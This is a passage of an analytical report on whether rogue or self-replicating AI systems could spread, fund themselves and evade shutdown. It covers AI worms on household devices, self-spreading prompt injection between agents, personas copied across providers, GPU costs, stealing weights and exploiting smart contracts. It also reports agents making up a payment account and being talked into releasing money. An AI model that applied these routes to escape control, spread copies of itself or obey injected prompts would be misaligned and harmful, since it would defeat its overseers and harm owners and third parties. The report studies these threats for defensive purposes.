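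Either total is small. A thousand to 1,600 copies on ordinary servers, at 50 tokens a second each, would write as much. Renting the 40 GPUs would cost $100 to $160 an hour at about the rate Palisade paid for its larger model. An AI system with money would therefore gain little computing power from two million television boxes, but it would have a place to run where no cloud company could close its account.

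The number of copies is a poor guide to harm here. On tasks that require reasoning, the 133,000 very slow copies could do no more work than about a thousand ordinary ones. But all two million devices could help flood a target with traffic, because that requires no reasoning and botnets already do it without AI.

### How fast it would spread

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm like this to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Growing from 15 boxes to 2 million takes about 17 doublings. If each took three days, the whole process would take 51 days, whereas at Mirai's initial pace it would take about 21 hours. (Mirai didn't keep up that pace for long.)

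Slow growth makes the worm easier to contain. An infection shrinks if the average copy disappears before it produces one successor. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a copy produces a successor about every 4.3 days, so defenders would have to clean the average device within that time. For Mirai at its fastest, they would have had less than two hours.

Someone would have to notice the infection before cleaning a device, and the owner of a television box that has become slightly slow has little reason to suspect one. Internet providers are better placed to notice, since a model's weights take up gigabytes, but television boxes already download gigabytes every evening. Large uploads from one would be more suspicious. Prevention is probably more effective than cleaning. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices, and such a ban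 would have kept Mirai out of many of them. It doesn't protect boxes already in people's homes or stop criminals from infecting boxes before sale.

### Is the threat new?

The study drew a lot of scepticism. The most detailed criticism came from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, an operating system widely used on servers. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that Anthropic's own test software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had deliberately left the targets open. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim.

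Kurtzer is right about the headline claim, because GLM-5.2 set up copies of a different model instead of itself. His complaint that the researchers told the agents to spread is weaker, because the experiment tested ability, and a criminal could give the same instruction. According to The Dispute Index, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The experiments support that reading, which is more modest than Anthropic's warning.

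Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, describes the threat as "less novel than it seems", and the history of botnets supports this. Household devices have been easy to capture for a decade. The lack of a central off switch, which Anthropic emphasises, is also familiar. Hajime, a worm that appeared in the same year as Mirai, passed commands directly between infected devices, so the police had no command server to seize. It spread to roughly 300,000 devices without using a language model.

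A model lets a worm deal with devices that the worm's author never planned for. That helps very little on 15 identical boxes, but it could matter more in a home with a dozen gadgets from different makers, or after a manufacturer had fixed the flaw that the worm first used. Nobody has shown a small model doing this while running on the devices themselves at 0.39 tokens a second.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that experts doubted whether a botnet could take over the internet, as Dario Amodei feared one might. The figures for television boxes partly support their doubts. A worm confined to such devices could be a lasting nuisance and send a lot of fraudulent email, but it would be poorly suited to anything that requires fast, skilled work.

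### Prompts that spread by themselves

The notes that helped Anthropic's small model were plain text, and they changed what later copies could do without changing the model's weights. Text alone can also spread harmful behaviour from one agent to another, if the agents already have models to run on.

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, so an email assistant may treat a sentence in a stranger's message as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the order includes copying the text into messages to other people, and their assistants follow it too, the text spreads like a computer worm. A few hundred words of such text take up about 2 kilobytes, while the weights of even a small model are about two million times larger.

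*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) demonstrated such a worm in a closed network of email assistants that drew on earlier messages to draft replies. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named it Morris II, after Robert Morris's worm. A message containing the self-spreading prompt made an assistant send out private information or spam, along with a copy of the prompt, without the recipient having to click on anything. The worm worked with models from OpenAI and Google and with an open-weight model. How well it spread depended partly on how much earlier mail the assistant consulted.

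The same researchers later built a filter that detected every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. That is encouraging, but if one message in 10,000 carried a worm, the filter would raise about 150 false alarms for every worm it caught. The assistants they tested also sent replies without human approval. A person who read each draft before sending it would probably notice a paragraph of strange instructions.

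AgentWorm, which researchers described in March 2026, applied the idea to agents with more freedom than an email assistant. These agents run for long periods, keep settings and memory between tasks, use tools and exchange messages with other agents. In a test environment, one message could be enough to start the spread. An agent that accepted the message's instructions stored them, so they survived a restart, and later passed them to other agents. The attack worked with several models, though by no means every time.

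This is more serious than the email worm because an agent with a memory can store the bad text and may act on it for weeks, using whatever access its owner has given it. A chatbot that forgets each conversation is harmful only while the text is in the current conversation.

Whether such a prompt spreads or dies out depends on numbers that vary a great deal. As an invented example, suppose an infected agent writes to 50 people, 10% of them have an agent that reads and answers messages unsupervised, and 30% of those agents obey the prompt:

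50 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.5 new infections

With an obedience rate of 30%, each infection would cause an average of 1.5 new ones, so one initial infection would lead to about 58 in the tenth round. If better training cut the rate to 10%, each infection would cause an average of only half a new one, and the outbreak would soon end. Agents are becoming more common, so each infection could spread to more of them, while developers are working to lower the obedience rate.

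Large numbers of AI agents already read each other's messages. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them. The site's standard instructions told agents to come back every few hours and follow the latest guidance there. Wiz also found a flaw that would have let an outsider edit posts on the site, and a harmful edit could have reached many agents without spreading from one to the next. The operators fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it.

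### A persona that moves between providers

The text that spreads could also describe a character, including its name, aims and past conversations. A person or an agent could give that description to a model from OpenAI, then to one from Anthropic or Google, and each would play the character in its own way. The character could spread like this without anyone transferring model weights, and no company would host the only copy.

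Something similar has already happened, though people did the copying. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples, many from Reddit. From the spring of that year, long conversations with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT running GPT-4o, produced similar personas that talked about spirals and awakening. Some users came to regard these personas as conscious partners and published "seeds", texts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", texts meant to restore a persona later, sometimes on another company's model.

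Lopez's word "parasitic" describes the pattern, which doesn't require the model to plan anything. Texts that move people to repost them become common, as chain letters did. The evidence is a collection of striking cases, so it can't show how many users were involved or how faithfully a persona carried over.

The main weakness of using a persona to spread harmful aims is probably that it may not be reproduced accurately. Unlike a copy of the weights, a description given to a different model produces a character that resembles the original only as closely as the description and the new model's training allow. Vaid's cheating experiments showed how differently two companies' models can respond to the same text, so instructions that turn one company's agents against their owners may have no effect on another's.

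### Who could shut each kind down

Copies on household devices would be weak and slow, but no single company or government could switch them all off. An agent that had accepted a self-spreading prompt could run on a leading model at full speed and at its owner's expense, but the company serving that model could intervene at any time.

| | Ordinary botnet | Model copies on household devices | Self-spreading prompt | Persona that people pass on |
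|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | A small program | A program and gigabytes of weights | A few hundred words | A description and past conversations |
| Where the model runs | No model needed | On the devices | Wherever the victim's agent gets its model | With any provider the user chooses |
| Who can stop it | Police, if it has command servers | Owners, makers and internet providers, each for some of the devices | Model providers for all their customers; makers of the harness; agents' owners | Providers, each for its own models; users |
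| Main difficulty | Operators set up new servers | Most owners never notice | New wording, and open-weight models | Users may want to keep it |

A model provider can search the traffic through its servers for a known harmful prompt, block it and retrain the model to ignore it. These steps protect all of its customers at once. But agents can reword a prompt as they pass it on, so a search for exact phrases would miss some versions. The provider also has no control over agents that use an open-weight model on their owners' machines.

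Personas also make it politically harder to withdraw a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users who were attached to it protested, and within days the company made it available again to paying customers. Most of the protesters had no connection to Lopez's spiral personas, but their reaction showed that people may resist a model's withdrawal for their own reasons.

After a provider fixes its model so that a prompt no longer works, the text remains in mailboxes, shared files and agents' memories. If an agent's owner later switches to a cheaper model without the fix, the same text could start to spread again.

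## Limits of hardware, access and upkeep

An agent that obeys a self-spreading prompt uses a model that somebody else hosts and pays for. An AI system without such a host has to find machines powerful enough to run it, obtain weights it can copy to them, and keep everything working for months. Critics of the argument about reach think at least one of these tasks would stop the system or limit it to too few copies to matter.

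### Machines big enough

A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the memory each one takes up, usually between half a byte and two bytes. Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

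The table assumes a connection of one gigabit per second and GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. It leaves out the extra memory a copy needs for the text it is working on. The last row is hypothetical, because developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes.

| Model | Size of weights | Time to transfer | GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1 |
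| The larger Qwen in Palisade's tests | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 7 |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 10,000 GB | 22 hours | 125 |

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that replicating a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network". He thought anything as powerful as Claude Mythos would currently need too much hardware to replicate itself. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

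His objection is still a good one for the largest models. In an online debate about rogue AI systems, one participant estimated that running a 10-terabyte model on ordinary servers would take about 20 machines with eight GPUs each, joined by a data-centre connection that would be only just fast enough. A worm would have to capture all 20 machines in the same place and keep control of them all.

Most GPUs also belong to a few large companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies can afford excellent security, but they rent many of their machines to customers who may be careless with passwords.

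Someone may notice the copy running even if the transfer of the weights goes undetected. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so their owners have good reason to keep them busy. A copy running on those chips would slow down the owners' work, which is much easier to notice than a slightly slow television box.

The best argument against hardware as a lasting limit is that models of any given ability keep getting smaller. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Palisade's results fit the same trend, since the 27-billion-weight Qwen model replicated more reliably than the 122-billion-weight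 one. Hardware therefore seems to delay the spread of a given ability by about a year, though this trend doesn't help a system that needs the very best model.

### Outbidding lawful users

A system that can't capture GPUs could rent them, but it would have to pay the market price. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that this price will rise steeply as AI improves. If one H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, could run an AI system as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current wages, or about $28.50 an hour, which Patel puts at 15 times the going rate.

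Supply can't easily catch up. Patel attributes the leading labs' threefold yearly growth in computing power to better chips, new factories, and AI's growing share of the factory capacity that used to serve phones and other devices:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

He expects the last of these factors to start running out by the end of 2027. Without it, growth would fall to about 1.7 times a year. Companies with no revenue would then struggle to compete for hardware, and an AI system in hiding would presumably struggle more.

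Patel wrote the piece in two hours and acknowledges that millions of extra software engineers might push down the price of engineering, and that people who predict shortages have often been wrong. But some independent evidence supports his argument. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs for immediate rental had sold out.

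By mid-October the H100 was renting for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Patel's predicted rent would be a tenfold rise from $2.74. Two of the newest chips cost far more, at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

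Older GPUs tell a different story. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked the median advertised price per hour across 75 providers:

| GPUs by year of release | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The middle group includes the GPU that ran Palisade's 27-billion-weight Qwen. Renting a thousand of these GPUs at the median price would cost $1,600 an hour. If Patel is right about a fifteenfold price rise and it applies to these older chips too, they would cost $24,000 an hour, and most criminals couldn't afford a long campaign.

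However, the system might need far fewer of them by then. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. Suppose that continued for two years while rents rose fifteenfold:

13 × 13 ÷ 15 ≈ 11

Running an AI system with today's abilities would still cost only about an eleventh as much. In Patel's future, the best AI becomes expensive. His argument therefore applies strongly to a rogue system that has to compete with the latest models, whether for paid work or against defenders who use them, but much less to one that targets a small business whose security hasn't improved since 2026.

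The argument is also slightly circular when applied to rogue systems. An H100 would rent for $28.50 an hour only because a copy running on it could do work worth about that much. An equally able rogue copy could therefore earn its rent, if somebody would hire it. A less able copy, such as one running an older open-weight model, could not, because it would pay the same rent and do less work. Patel points out that high rents favour the best models, since a weaker one uses more hardware to get the same result.

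An AI system that gains access to GPUs by hacking pays no rent for them. Higher prices would make those machines more attractive to steal, but would also give their owners more reason to guard them.

### How fast copies would multiply

Suppose every copy tries to make one more copy each round and succeeds with probability p. On average, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p per round, so one copy becomes:

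(1 + p)ⁿ copies after n rounds

Palisade's chain across four countries averaged about 50 minutes per hop, according to The Decoder. At that pace, 12 hours is enough for 14.4 rounds. The first two values of p below are the laboratory success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

| p | Average copies after 12 hours | Time to double | Time to reach 5,100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
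| 0.81 | 5,100 | 58 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.33 | 61 | 2 hours | 25 hours |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 2.4 days | 30 days |

With p at 0.01, about 87% of cases would still have just one copy after 12 hours. A month later there could be thousands, if nobody had removed any.

On the open internet, p has to account for every step, including finding a machine with a suitable GPU and a way into it. Palisade had done that part in advance, so its success rates would overstate how fast a system could spread elsewhere.

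Searching for suitable machines may also lengthen each round rather than lower the odds of success, since an agent could reject an unsuitable machine without spending 50 minutes on it. If finding a good target took a day on average, each round would last nearly 25 hours, and reaching 5,100 copies would take 15 days instead of 12 hours, even with p at 0.81.

Palisade's public simulator uses the times and success rates from the experiment. The Decoder reports that, with unlimited targets, the simulator gives 13,000 copies for Opus after 12 hours. The simple formula gives the same number if each round takes 45 minutes instead of 50. Shortening each round by five minutes thus multiplies the result by 2.5, which is a good reason not to take any such total too seriously. Palisade describes the figure as an upper limit and says that stronger defences would stop most attempts immediately.

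The total of 13,000 copies also assumes that every copy attacks as well as Opus. That would require an Opus-like system that copies its own weights, which nobody has tested. In the experiment, Claude installed copies of Qwen, a weaker model. If the original Claude agent kept making copies at its 81% rate and each Qwen copy made more at 19%, there would be about 48 copies after 12 hours.

Growth also stops when the targets run out. If only 1,000 reachable machines had both a suitable GPU and a weakness the system could exploit, it could capture at most 1,000, whatever its success rate. The actual number of such machines probably matters more than the difference between a 33% and an 81% success rate, but there seems to be no published estimate of it.

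### Whose weights, and who can cut them off

A closed model such as Claude or GPT normally has no access to its own weights when customers use it. To take them, it would have to break into the developer's systems and move hundreds of gigabytes or more out of a company whose business depends on keeping the weights secret.

The developer of a closed model can also cut off access to it. If the model spread its harness to a thousand machines, each copy would still send its requests to the developer, which could stop them all by closing the accounts they use.

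This is a strong objection to the idea that a leading closed model could escape, and there is little public evidence to rebut it. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, included taking model weights among its 201 tasks, and some models succeeded, but only against simple security. Neither the Palisade team nor the Toronto team tested an agent against a developer's real defences.

Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download one and run it without sending requests to a company. Clark notes in *Import AI 467* that the Toronto worm was designed to need only an open-weight model and a single GPU. He calls such worms "self-sustaining", which slightly overstates their independence, since the researchers supplied the GPUs in the main runs. But he is right that no AI company could have cut the worm off.

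According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber skills that October. Given the lag in cyber skills, an open-weight model with the hacking skills that Mythos showed in April would have been expected in October or November. In a controlled test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

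This answers the objection for AI worms in general, but not for a misaligned closed model. If Anthropic's best model had harmful aims, a Chinese company's release of a similar model six months later would not help it escape. The closed model could install the open one elsewhere, as Claude installed Qwen, but the open model would not be a copy of it.

A developer's own staff may give a model much more access than customers do. A participant in the online debate pointed out that an AI system not capable enough to keep itself running after escaping could still use its access inside the developer, where controls might be minimal, to cause serious problems. The developer already provides such a system's hardware and keeps it running.

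### Keeping going for months

According to a 2025 study described by Live Science, the ability to copy itself does not make an AI system dangerous, and its autonomy, persistence, aims and access matter far more. A system running on its own has to pay its bills, repair faults, replace machines it loses and keep track of its work. Renting one H100 costs about $24,000 a year at October's price.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, had AI agents run a small business. Each agent started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task. But every model failed badly in some runs. Some agents misread a delivery date and never recovered, and one treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.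 The failures didn't coincide with the models running out of room for text, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and asked customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop lost money. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, it mostly made a profit, though staff could still persuade the AI to consider some terrible deals.

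Scores in the simulation have risen too. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on a later version that lasts a simulated year. The best model a few months earlier had reached about $5,500. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus 4.6's profit of about $7,500 would have paid for less than four months of one H100.

Newer models are much stronger, but none of the six tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard the institute expects of its staff. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch's *Our latest work* summarised the results in November 2026. The test is only indirect evidence about whether an escaped system could keep itself running, because that doesn't require writing good research reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded in February that systems at the time lacked the abilities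 needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

Small error rates add up over months. If a single serious mistake ends the whole operation, a system needs a 99.2% chance of avoiding one each day to have a 50% chance of lasting 90 days. The real odds could be worse because defenders may be looking for the system, or better because most mistakes don't end the operation.

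With many copies, the operation can survive as long as new copies appear faster than old ones fail. If a share d of the copies disappears each round, the growth factor becomes:

1 + p − d

With p at 0.01 and rounds of 50 minutes, a copy takes about three and a half days to produce a successor. If copies last a week on average, their number doubles about every five days. If they last only two days, their number halves about every three days. The population can therefore survive even if individual copies are quite unreliable, and ordinary software could handle routine jobs such as restarting a program. The Conficker worm was still turning up on computers a decade after its authors had abandoned it, even though it could not repair anything.

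This reply holds only if copies fail at different times. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the same bad decision about money or security could ruin all of them at around the same time.

It would still be wrong to infer from the vending machines that long unaided operation is impossible.

 The trend in the business experiments is upward, and none of the published ones tested the newest models as fugitives.

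### A share of the world's GPUs

The online debate about rogue systems was largely about how much hardware they could hold. Sceptics argued that such a system would have far less computing power than the leading developers and would become easier to find as it grew. They also thought that if the world could agree to slow AI development, it could also agree to keep GPUs from rogue systems.

Their opponents conceded that a rogue system would probably not get as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, and they thought its position would worsen as governments and companies took more care over new chips. They claimed only that the system would be hard to shut down completely, because many GPUs are untracked, some countries would have looser rules than others, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate every cell of an insurgency or a hacker network.

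Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Renting 5 per cent of that, or 750,000, would cost about $18 billion a year at October's price, which a fugitive system is very unlikely to be able to raise. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year.

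An AI system may need only a small share of the chip stock to do harm. The 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulator, at two GPUs each, would occupy less than 0.2% of it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on an efficient open-weight model. A thousandth of those chips could run 1.9 million agents, which would be far too little to compete in building better AI but ample for fraud or sabotage.

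By the same arithmetic, everyone else has 999 times as much hardware. Some of it could run agents that look for intruders, but that helps only if people run them.

Evidence on chip smuggling supports the claim that complete control would be difficult. Stewart reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with known cases of smuggling but doesn't prove that smuggling caused it. Still, smugglers have companies, warehouses and staff, and a rogue AI system would have to recruit people to provide them.

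The location of AI computing power supports the sceptics' case. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These two governments could therefore restrict most of the supply if they chose to and could agree on what to look for.

### Which obstacles are weakening

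Improving the models is enough to weaken some of these obstacles, but the ones that depend on who owns the machines and the model weights have held up better.

| Obstacle | Direction by late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed for a given ability | Weakening fast | Cost falls about 13-fold a year |
| Skill at setting up a copy | Weakening fast | Success rose from 6% to 81% within a year |
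| Lack of weights to run | Weak for open models | They trail closed models by four to seven months |
| Developers' control of closed weights | No clear change | No public test against real defences |
| Rent for the newest GPUs | Growing stronger | Median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in two years |
| Concentrated ownership of GPUs | Growing stronger | Five companies' share rose from 63% to 71% in under two years |
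| Long unaided operation | Weakening, from a high level | Business simulations improved, but the best models still fall short of employees |
| Scarcity of vulnerable machines with GPUs | Unknown | No published count |

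## Money and financial markets

An AI system that has to rent its hardware needs an income. The argument's third premise makes two separate claims, that the system could get an income and that it could act on markets. Money extends a system's reach because it buys computing power, services and people's help. Markets can spread the damage from one mistake or attack to thousands of firms within minutes. A system could do that kind of damage without any money of its own if a bank let it trade with the bank's money.

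### Holding money without a bank

To spend money, an AI system needs somewhere to keep it, a way to authorise payments, and sellers who will accept them. A bank account would do, but only people and registered organisations can open one, and banks have to check who they are. The system would need stolen or forged documents, or a person willing to open the account for it, which criminals already pay people to do.

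Opening a cryptocurrency wallet requires no documents. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number that wallet software uses to sign payments, can spend its bitcoin. Any program can generate a key in a fraction of a second, and the network accepts a correctly signed payment whether a person or a program signed it. A copy of an AI system could keep the key in the same file as its instructions, and every other copy with that file could spend from the same wallet. But anyone who seized one copy's machine could empty the wallet for all of them. In 2021 the FBI obtained a private key and recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that an American fuel pipeline company had paid to the DarkSide gang.

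AI systems have already been given money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X, although its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. Later that year the makers of a game called Freysa gave an agent a wallet and told it never to release the money. Players paid for each message they sent it, and the 482nd message persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. An agent that holds money has to withstand repeated attempts to persuade it to give the money away.

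Identity checks matter most when an AI system tries to spend money. Most large economies require exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money to check their customers' identities. The big cloud companies usually require a bank card, but some smaller server companies accept cryptocurrency and ask for very little identification.

The authorities can also have some cryptocurrency frozen. Much of the trade uses stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars, and the largest issuers can block the tokens in any wallet. Nobody can do this to bitcoin, though exchanges can refuse coins they know are stolen. Freezing didn't work well after North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from an exchange in February 2025. Two months later, the exchange's chief executive said companies had frozen about 4% of the money and about 28% had become untraceable. Those hackers had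 years of practice, and an AI system attempting such a theft for the first time might lose a lot more of what it stole.

### Agents that pay with permission

Agents with lawful owners can make payments much more easily. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa announced programmes that give an agent a substitute for the cardholder's number, which the cardholder can restrict or cancel. That September Google published a protocol in which each purchase carries a signed record of what the user authorised. With x402, a system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, a program needs only a wallet to pay another program in stablecoins.

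Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has warned that regulators will have to settle questions of consent, liability and fraud as AI agents begin to buy things for consumers, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

A limit on what an AI agent can spend protects each owner better than it protects owners as a group. If a million people each let an agent spend £100 without asking, a fault shared by all the agents could cost their owners £100 million without any agent exceeding its limit.

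An AI system with money can also hire people to do things software can't. In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for errands in the physical world. A system that needed someone to collect a parcel or show a passport would only have to convince that person that it would pay.

### Stealing from smart contracts

An AI system without a lawful income might steal money. Smart contracts are an obvious target because these blockchain programs hold cryptocurrency and move it without an employee approving each payment. The code of many smart contracts is public, so an agent can study it before attempting a theft.

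In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and a research training programme called MATS, published a test of how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave agents up to an hour with each one on a private simulation of the blockchain. An agent succeeded if it found a flaw and ended up with more currency than it started with. Ten models, given eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

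That total is hard to interpret because the models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the contracts in this later group, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best result was 2% and about $5,000.

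Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm such abilities could cause, but it is a rather shaky one. Two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the money, so the other 17 brought in about $22,000 each on average. The researchers also picked contracts they knew were vulnerable, and they gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with, which no escaped system would have. Their estimate that the amount taken doubled every 1.3 months depends on the same few large thefts, and they expect that trend to level off.

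Their other experiment is closer to what a thief would face. They had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476:

$3,694 − $3,476 = $218 profit

At October 2026 prices, $218 would rent one H100 GPU for about 80 hours. People also found the two flaws that the agents had found. Four days after the agents found one of them, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw.

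The margin has probably widened since then. Xiao and colleagues found that the computing cost of a successful exploit was falling by about 22% every two months. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a similar test, in which GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a little over 70% of the flaws, compared with around a third for GPT-5, a model about six months older. But thieves using the same models would find the same flaws, and only the first to exploit a flaw would get the money.

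Defenders can use these agents too, and at $1.22 per contract, a check costs almost nothing compared with what a large contract holds. Getting a flaw fixed can be harder. When the researchers tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts, one didn't answer, and they found no way to contact the other.

An AI system with these skills could probably steal enough money to keep a few copies of itself running. One lucky find could pay for much more computing, since $4.6 million is enough to rent a thousand older GPUs for about four months.

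### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best evidence on how fast markets can spread harm comes from two accidents that happened long before today's AI agents and involved nothing most people would now call AI.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried a long summary of their findings. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and offers to buy the main stock index future, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by more than half since the morning. Then:

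1. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the futures at first. From 2.41 they were selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
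3. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same moment, to profit from the gap between the two prices. This carried the fall into the stock market.
4. At 2.45 and 13 seconds the high-frequency firms began passing futures rapidly among themselves. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%.
5. At 2.45 and 28 seconds the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the future for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.
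6. Many individual shares kept falling, because trading firms' own programs had paused and their staff were trying to work out whether the prices were real. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.
7. By about 3 pm most prices were back to normal.

The selling program's rule was a mistake because trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. The program sold 9% of trading volume, so at 30,000 contracts a minute it would sell 2,700. If high-frequency firms passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyer had appeared. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many futures, using several programs and some human traders, but this time the sale took 20 minutes.

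The crash came from the way the programs reacted to each other, although MarketWatch's headline attributes it to one algorithm. Most of the programs did what their owners had designed them to do that day. Testing each program alone would probably not have revealed the danger, and the same is true of AI agents from different companies that interact in a market.

A person may also have contributed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using software to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered on 6 May, and the official findings of 2010 don't mention him. If his orders did matter, regulators spent months studying the accident without noticing the manipulation.

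### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to one computer.

Knight had written new code for the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the part of this code that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold, and they never tested what was left. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, it kept sending new orders to the market because, without that count, the old code could not stop when it had traded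 enough shares.

While trying to fill 212 small orders, the firm made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alarms and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

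Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The firm merged with a rival the following year.

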